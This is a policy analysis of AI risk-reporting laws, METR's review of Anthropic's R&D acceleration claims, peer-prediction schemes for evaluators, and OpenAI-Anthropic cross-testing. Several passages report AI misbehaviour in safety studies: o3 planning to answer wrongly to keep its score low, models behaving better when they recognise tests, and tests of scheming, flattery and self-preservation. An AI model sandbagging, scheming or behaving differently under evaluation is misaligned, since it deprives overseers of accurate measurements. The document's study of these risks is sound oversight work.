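The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Those that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the office a report on each model's risks by the time they release the model. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue,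 or €15 million if that is more. The offenses include deliberately or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

An enforcer needs evidence of the truth to punish a false statement under these laws. Suppose two models both deserve a danger score of 40, and their developers report 35 and 40. California's attorney general would have to show that 35 was materially false and not a reasonable estimate before fining the first developer. The mirrored rule would take 2 points from that developer at once, just because its rival reported a higher score. But if the developers had reported 40 and 45, the mirrored rule would penalize the honest one, while the attorney general would have no case against it.

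### How the fines compare with revenue

The state fines are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $128,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum fines with that figure. Its last column shows the largest gain each fine would deter if a lying developer had a 2.5 percent chance of paying it, as in the earlier audit examples. The calculations are this report's own, and the European figure assumes annual revenue of four times this quarter's.

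| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | 8 minutes | $25,000 |
| A later violation in New York | $3 million | 23 minutes | $75,000 |
| European Union, 3 percent of annual revenue | About $2 billion | 11 days | About $51 million |

Suppose a low danger score lets the company avoid a week's delay to a product that brings in a tenth of its revenue. That week is worth about $130 million in sales. The company's gain would be smaller, because serving customers costs money, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. But even if the state caught every lie, a $1 million fine would outweigh the gain only if the gain was less than 1/130 of those sales. The maximum European fine would be enough to outweigh the full $130 million if the chance of paying it was above about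 6 percent.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to July 15. In it, Anthropic said that AI had made the company's own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic chose this threshold itself and had recently changed it. The contents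 list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since its previous report.

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

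METR's evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more access than METR expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, so it checked Anthropic's conclusions against Anthropic's records.

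METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less definite. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

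METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, November 5, 2026).

On the same day, METR published a longer study of Anthropic's progress up to October. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

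Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what it concealed. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the research down.

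Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying they protected commercially sensitive details.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and in a securities filing from early November it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, it filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On November 9, in the technical report for its new model Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.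 Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. Because the policy counts expectations, Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without conceding that its August statement was wrong.

The timing suggests that METR influenced the change but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had another reason to be careful, because under American securities law investors can sue over a materially misleading share offering without showing that the company meant to mislead them. It was also addressing investors, and a company selling shares may be less reluctant to tell them that its research is accelerating than to tell a regulator.

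The laws on false statements would probably not have applied to the August report. A speed-up of 1.97 is less than two, so Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true. A prosecutor could argue that it was misleading, but METR's estimate for October was too uncertain to settle the matter, and Anthropic could reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Readers were still less informed than they could have been, because the public version left out a doubt that Anthropic had written down.

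### Could a rival's report have revealed the same thing?

Comparing Anthropic's report with a rival's would probably not have helped. Suppose a competitor truthfully reported that AI made its research 1.5 times as fast. Under a rule that rewards the higher report, Anthropic would have collected a bonus for its figure of just under two, and the competitor would have paid the penalty. Anthropic would have lost only if a rival had reported two or more. Even then, a regulator couldn't have told whether Anthropic was understating its progress or making less progress than its rival.

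METR's own figures show how misleading data from rivals can be. Part of its assessment used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A regulator that had only the lower figure might have concluded that Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate by a wide margin.

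Rivals also can't test Anthropic's unreleased models, which mattered most here. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Scores for the unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. A competitor without access to those scores would have had no good basis for contradicting Anthropic.

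Two companies might also measure different things. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates what it would take for AI to double the pace of capability improvement. Capabilities depend on both computing power and software, so if computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast. She estimates that it has to improve roughly two to three times as fast, allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Software progress also depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

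Two developers in the same position could therefore honestly report 2 and 9 if one measured capabilities and the other measured researchers' work. The mirrored rule would penalize the developer that chose the narrower measure.

METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports did help. Both described the same models at the same date, so differences between models couldn't explain a gap between them the way they could explain a gap between two rivals' reports. A regulator could ask every developer for the internal version of its risk report and look for such gaps. This would work less well once developers expected it, because they could write the same cautious sentence in both versions.

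### Other checks in 2025 and 2026

METR had already criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. That report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

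In response, Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR published its original criticism together with its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes the expected changes into account, and recommended reading the original criticism. METR thought that even with these changes, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate research completely. The dispute over the August report centered on that same possibility.

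The February case would be a problem for any rule that pays for accurate scores. Anthropic's conclusion was right as far as METR could tell, but its evidence was inadequate, which METR could identify because it read the reasoning. A regulator that saw only a number would have accepted the report, and auditing that number would have given it no grounds for a fine.

METR's tests of particular models also depend on the developers' help. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities. The results were consistent with ordinary progress, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic suggested that this interpretation was right. The year before, METR used another AI model to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found it unlikely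 that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the test made METR more confident in the results, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

These checks can catch poor arguments and honest mistakes, but they are weak protection against deliberate lies. In 2025, after reviewing Anthropic's claim that two earlier models posed very little risk of sabotage, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

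The terms also give developers some control over what the public reads. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers see only published reviews, so they can't tell how often developers have used such a veto.

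A developer has disclosed some of the most damaging facts itself, with no penalty in place. In the August report, Anthropic said that for eleven months, until April 2026, it had not run its bioweapon filters on its contractors' conversations with its models, which numbered 133 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). No competitor could have known this, and a comparison of danger scores would not have revealed it, because the gap was in the safeguards rather than the models' capabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he had been skeptical of such reports but changed his mind after reading how much Anthropic had revealed voluntarily. He adds that this assumes the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

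A regulator that heavily penalized comparatively low scores might get better numbers but fewer disclosures of this kind. Lawyers who expect rivals and auditors to check every line would have good reason to cut whatever the law does not require.

### What each system lacks for targeted audits

All four laws let developers describe risk in their own terms, so none produces scores that a regulator could compare directly. Each law would also need other changes before a regulator could choose what to audit by comparing reports.

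California's Office of Emergency Services could use the summaries it receives to look for the developer that reports the least risk, but the law doesn't give it auditors to send. New York's new office will have the companies' published frameworks and incident reports, neither of which measures how dangerous a model is. Both states could hire evaluators, but with a maximum fine of $1 million or $3 million, even well-targeted inspections would make little difference to a company of Anthropic's size.

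Illinois will audit every large developer every year, so there is less need to compare reports to decide whom to audit. With rare random audits, the fine had to exceed 1,200 points to stop two developers from reporting 10 for models that deserved 40. If both developers are sure to be audited, and an audit establishes the deserved score half the time, a fine above 60 points is enough. If both report 0 for models that deserve 100, the fine must exceed 200. Auditors could still compare reports to decide where to spend more time, but they would have to test the models themselves to catch developers' weak tests.

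The European Commission already collects reports from many developers, can test their models and can impose fines large enough to affect their behavior. But it decides case by case whether to examine a model, so a developer can't work out how much reporting a higher danger score would lower its chance of an examination. The Commission could commit publicly to examining some models each year, grouping models that are likely to be similar and choosing more often those with the lowest reported danger in each group.

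METR has come closest to seeing several companies' private evidence at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the AI agents they use internally. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A single evaluator with that access could compare companies on the same evidence and look harder at any that seemed to be understating its risk. But the companies took part voluntarily, and one that drew extra scrutiny for reporting the lowest risk could decline to take part next time.

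## Could independent tests of the same model replace audits?

Different developers' reports are hard to compare because their models differ. If several evaluators tested the same model, they would all be trying to measure the same level of danger, much as Basu's travelers both knew the same price. A regulator could then pay each evaluator according to how well its finding predicts another's. Economists call this peer prediction, and it can give evaluators a reason to be honest even if nobody learns how dangerous the model really is.

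*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are already expanding their work with outside evaluators, though there are doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Both doubts matter for peer prediction, which works badly if evaluators make the same mistakes or have other reasons to lie. The calculations for AI evaluators below are original.

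### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. An evaluator's test correctly flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Two evaluators test every model separately, and their mistakes are independent.

The first evaluator finds danger in 170 models, of which 80 are dangerous and 90 are safe. The second finds danger in 73 of those 170 (43 percent) and in 97 of the 830 models that the first considered safe (12 percent).

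If the regulator paid the evaluators for agreeing, an evaluator that found danger would do better to hide it, because there is a 57 percent chance that the other evaluator found nothing. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement would discourage the first buyer from complaining.

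### How peer prediction works

Miller and colleagues solve this by treating each report as a forecast of another evaluator's report. If the first evaluator reports danger, the regulator forecasts a 43 percent chance that the second will report danger too. If the first reports no danger, the regulator forecasts a 12 percent chance that the second will report danger. The regulator then pays the first evaluator according to how accurate the forecast was.

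This requires a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives people their highest expected score only when their forecast matches what they believe. One such rule doubles the probability that the forecast gave to the actual result, then subtracts the squares of the forecast's probabilities for the two possible results. If both evaluators report danger, for example, each scores 2 × 0.43 − 0.43² − 0.57², or 0.35. The table multiplies the scores by 100, and its last two columns assume that the other evaluator is honest.

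| Evaluator's report | Score if the other reports danger | Score if the other reports no danger | Average score if its test found danger | Average score if its test found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 35 | 63 | 51 | 60 |
| No danger | −56 | 97 | 31 | 79 |

An evaluator that found danger expects 51 points for saying so and 31 for hiding it. One that found nothing expects 79 points for an honest report and 60 for a false alarm. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. The regulator can avoid penalties without changing the incentives by adding the same amount to every score.

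Peer prediction's payments depend only on the reports, as they do under the mirrored rule. The truth still matters because an evaluator's test result changes what it expects the other evaluator to report. Under the mirrored rule, a developer that knows the true score can also predict an honest rival's report, but it does best by reporting one point more. Under peer prediction, an evaluator does best by reporting honestly when the other evaluator does.

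Independent tests can replace audits only if one evaluator's finding helps predict the other's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a scheme, devised during AI-assisted economic research, that was meant to encourage honest grading but didn't meet this condition. An internal reviewer rejected it because it scored each grader against a number that was independent of what the grader had seen, so it couldn't reward honesty.

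Payments must also be large enough to make testing worthwhile. An evaluator that skipped the test and always reported no danger would average 71 points, about 3 fewer than an honest evaluator that ran it. If the test costs $100,000, each point would have to be worth about $30,000. An evaluator that reported no danger would then receive $4.6 million less if the other evaluator reported a danger than if the other agreed. Miller and colleagues prove that multiplying the scores by a large enough number always makes the work worthwhile, but that number can be very large when danger is rare and a guess is usually right.

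### When everyone gives the same answer

Evaluators can do even better by ignoring their tests. If both always report no danger, each gets 97 points, compared with an average of 75 if both are honest. Neither would gain by switching, because an evaluator who reports danger while the other doesn't gets only 63. Jurca and Faltings (2009) explain in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that if such a scheme has two possible findings and compares each report with just one other, there is always at least one equilibrium in which everybody gives the same answer and earns more than if everybody were honest.

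Their remedy requires at least four evaluators. An evaluator earns the main payment when all but one of the others agree with it, and a small payment when it alone disagrees. So if all four always reported no danger, any of them could gain by reporting danger. Jurca and Faltings prove that under these payments, honesty is the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed strategy.

Four evaluators could still collude by following different strategies. Suppose three always report no danger and the fourth always reports danger. The three collect the main payment every time, the fourth collects the small one, and none of them can gain by changing its report. If they took turns being the one that reports danger, they would earn nearly three times as much as honest evaluators in the example above. Jurca and Faltings point out that this is often impractical for anonymous online reviewers,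 but it would be much easier for a few AI evaluation organizations that know each other.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a way to score evaluators who each judge several tasks. In a simple version for AI models, an evaluator gains a point if its report on a model matches another evaluator's report on the same model, and loses a point if its report matches the other's report on a different model. Evaluators that always report no danger match in both comparisons, so they score zero.

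In the example, honest evaluators agree about the same model 80.6 percent of the time and about different models 71.8 percent of the time, so they earn an average of 0.088 points. Always reporting no danger is still an equilibrium, but it no longer earns more points than honesty. The regulator also doesn't need to know in advance how common danger is or how accurate the tests are.

However, this method needs several comparable tasks. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which uses a related method, assumes that the true answers to every problem in a batch follow the same statistical pattern. A regulator might have only a few new frontier models to compare each year. It could treat different abilities of one model as separate tasks, but the ability to help with hacking and the ability to help make a pathogen may not be equally common.

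Miller and colleagues suggest other defenses against collusion. The regulator could wait until it has all the reports before randomly choosing which ones to compare. It could also look for suspicious patterns and bring in an outside expert. But random pairing does little when every evaluator has joined the agreement, and bringing in an outside expert is in effect an audit. Jurca and Faltings conclude that no payment scheme can stop evaluators from lying if all of them can collude and pay each other.

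A regulator could run some tests of its own and compare evaluators' reports with the results. Suppose the evaluators have agreed always to report no danger, and the regulator secretly tests one model in ten, as accurately as they do. Under the scoring rule in the table, payments based on the regulator's tests would have to be about 16 times as large as those based on other comparisons before an evaluator that found danger would break the agreement. A few outside tests can therefore protect a much larger number of reports, but only if a lot of money depends on those tests.

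### What people and language models do

*Trick or Treat* (Gao et al., 2014) tested peer prediction in a controlled online experiment where people played the same reporting game repeatedly. Players coordinated on answers that revealed nothing about what they had seen, even in versions where some of these uninformative equilibria paid badly or didn't exist. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful. The payments apparently led people who would otherwise have answered honestly to guess what others would say.

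Earlier experiments that Miller and colleagues cite are more encouraging. With training and feedback, people learned that honesty was their best choice under a proper scoring rule. They had trouble with rules that mixed gains and losses, though a regulator can avoid losses by adding a constant to every payment. But these experiments tested whether people understood scoring rules, whereas Gao's players failed by coordinating with each other.

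Researchers have since applied peer prediction to AI. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models, and finds that it is effective and resists deception. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* has several AI judges report on the same questions, and treats their mistakes as independent because the judges run separately. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes even when they run separately. A language model also has no clients to please, so these results are weak evidence of how evaluation companies would behave.

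### Mistakes that evaluators share

In the first example, each evaluator misses 20 of the 100 dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, only about four of the models they miss will be the same. If both use the same flawed method, they may miss the same 20, and peer prediction will reward them for agreeing that those models are safe.

The model being tested can cause independent evaluators to make the same mistake. OpenAI (2025) describes a test that led its model o3 to believe a high score would cause some of its knowledge to be removed. The model's written reasoning included a plan to answer some questions wrongly to keep its score at or below 50 percent. If a model did this in every test, honest evaluators would all report the same misleadingly low score.

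Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, special training reduced o3's rate of covert misbehavior in tests from 13 to 0.4 percent. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may have come from models getting better at recognizing evaluations. A second evaluator using similar tests would not detect this effect.

Evaluators could even earn more by choosing a worse test. Suppose both secretly replace their own tests with the same public benchmark, which flags 17 percent of models for reasons unrelated to danger. They would agree about every model, and under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments each would earn an average of 0.28 points, more than three times as much as for honest work. A similar problem arises when developers report accurate results from weak tests. A regulator can deal with the evaluators' problem by specifying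 the tests or by checking how they were carried out, but such checking is again an audit.

Miller and colleagues discuss a related case in which an economist on a review panel knows how computer scientists will see a proposal. If the panel asks only for an overall opinion, the economist may adjust it toward what the next reviewer will probably say. Miller and colleagues recommend asking about each aspect separately, so that no useful information is left out. For AI models, this would mean separate findings on biology, hacking and other dangers instead of a single score.

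### When a lie is worth more than the fee

An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer may have a strong reason to hide a danger. Jurca and Faltings allow for this with a margin, Λ, the amount by which honesty must pay better than lying. If *x* is the chance that the other evaluator reports danger when one's own test has found it, and *y* is the chance when it hasn't, their cheapest payments for two evaluators are:

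- Λ(2 − *x* − *y*) / (*x* − *y*) to each if both report danger
- Λ(*x* + *y*) / (*x* − *y*) to each if both report no danger
- nothing if they disagree

In the example, *x* is 0.43 and *y* is 0.12. The table shows how much a regulator would have to pay to outweigh different gains from lying. The last row uses a week's sales of a major AI product as a rough upper limit on what a week's delay could cost a developer. The sales figure comes from the earlier comparison of fines with Anthropic's revenue.

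| Gain from lying | Payment if both report danger | Payment if both report no danger | Average payment to an honest evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $465,000 | $175,000 | $162,000 |
| $1 million | $4.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.6 million |
| $130 million | $605 million | $227 million | $211 million |

If the normal fee for a test is $100,000 and a favorable result would bring $1 million in future contracts, the regulator would have to pay an honest evaluator an average of about $1.6 million, or 16 times the normal fee. If less accurate tests caught only half of the dangerous models, the average payment would rise to $2.8 million.

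These payments discourage lies in both directions. A regulator that worried only about hidden dangers could pay a bonus only when both evaluators report danger. The bonus would have to be about $2.3 million to outweigh a gain of $1 million, but the regulator would pay it so rarely that the average cost would be about $170,000 per report.

That is far cheaper, but the regulator would have to know roughly how much the evaluator could gain by hiding a danger. If the gain were really less than about $270,000, the same bonus would encourage the evaluator to report dangers it hadn't found. If the two evaluators agreed to hide every danger, they would never receive the bonus, but each would keep the $1 million, which is as much as they would average by being honest.

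Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments could also offset a $1 million temptation at an average cost of about $170,000, if each point were worth about $1.9 million. If points were worth more than that, honesty would pay better than an agreement to hide every danger. However, evaluators would sometimes lose large sums unless the regulator added a fixed amount to every payment, which would raise the cost.

Reducing the temptation would usually be simpler. Evaluators would have less reason to please a developer if the regulator chose and paid them. Miller and colleagues likewise recommend choosing reviewers at random, keeping their reports anonymous and excluding those with a personal interest.

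### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Rival developers have the skill to test each other's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2025. OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, each company gave the other special access to versions with fewer safeguards. They shared only already public models, so Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

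The companies mostly tested how the models behaved rather than how much harm they could help someone cause. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at following their original instructions when a user tried to override them. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. On 13 tests of scheming, such as lying about an unfinished task, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

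Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviors including flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns about misuse. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

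The two companies agreed on some points. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both found that models trained to reason before answering resisted attempts to get around their safeguards better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. But the companies used different tests, so a regulator could not have applied peer prediction to the results. To forecast one company's finding from the other's, the regulator would have needed to know how often the two sets of tests agree.

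OpenAI also warned against direct comparisons because its staff knew their own models better and had developed many of the tests by looking for weaknesses in those models. Claude might have had other weaknesses that the tests missed. A rival's tests can therefore be unintentionally too easy.

OpenAI seems to have treated its competitor fairly. In one test of resistance to misuse, the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from errors in the automated grading, which more often marked Claude's cautious answers as failures. They could have made their own models look better by publishing the scores without this correction.

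But neither company had much to gain from a false report. The models were already on sale, no regulator was going to restrict them because of the results, and each company knew the other was about to publish its findings. This is a much easier test of honesty than one in which a bad report could delay a rival's next release.

Suppose a competitor's report of a danger would delay a product for a week, and 5 percent of the $130 million in lost sales would go to that competitor. It would gain $6.5 million by inventing a danger. With Jurca and Faltings's payments, the regulator would have to pay the competitor an average of about $10.5 million for each honest report. The developer would be tempted to hide a danger when testing its own model, so the two companies would be unlikely to collude on that report, but the regulator would have to outweigh both temptations.

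Developers can also cut off rivals' access to their models. Shortly after the exercise, Anthropic ended a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, claiming that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the events were unrelated, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* suggests that the companies remained interested in testing each other's models.

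Rivals may be more useful for designing tests than for reporting the results. OpenAI valued Anthropic's unusual scenarios, some of which covered behavior that OpenAI's own tests did not. It also thought more standardized testing tools would make future exercises easier, and that government institutes in the United States and Britain could help provide them. Independent evaluators could then run both companies' tests on both companies' models, so a regulator would get comparable findings without relying on either company to report on its competitor.
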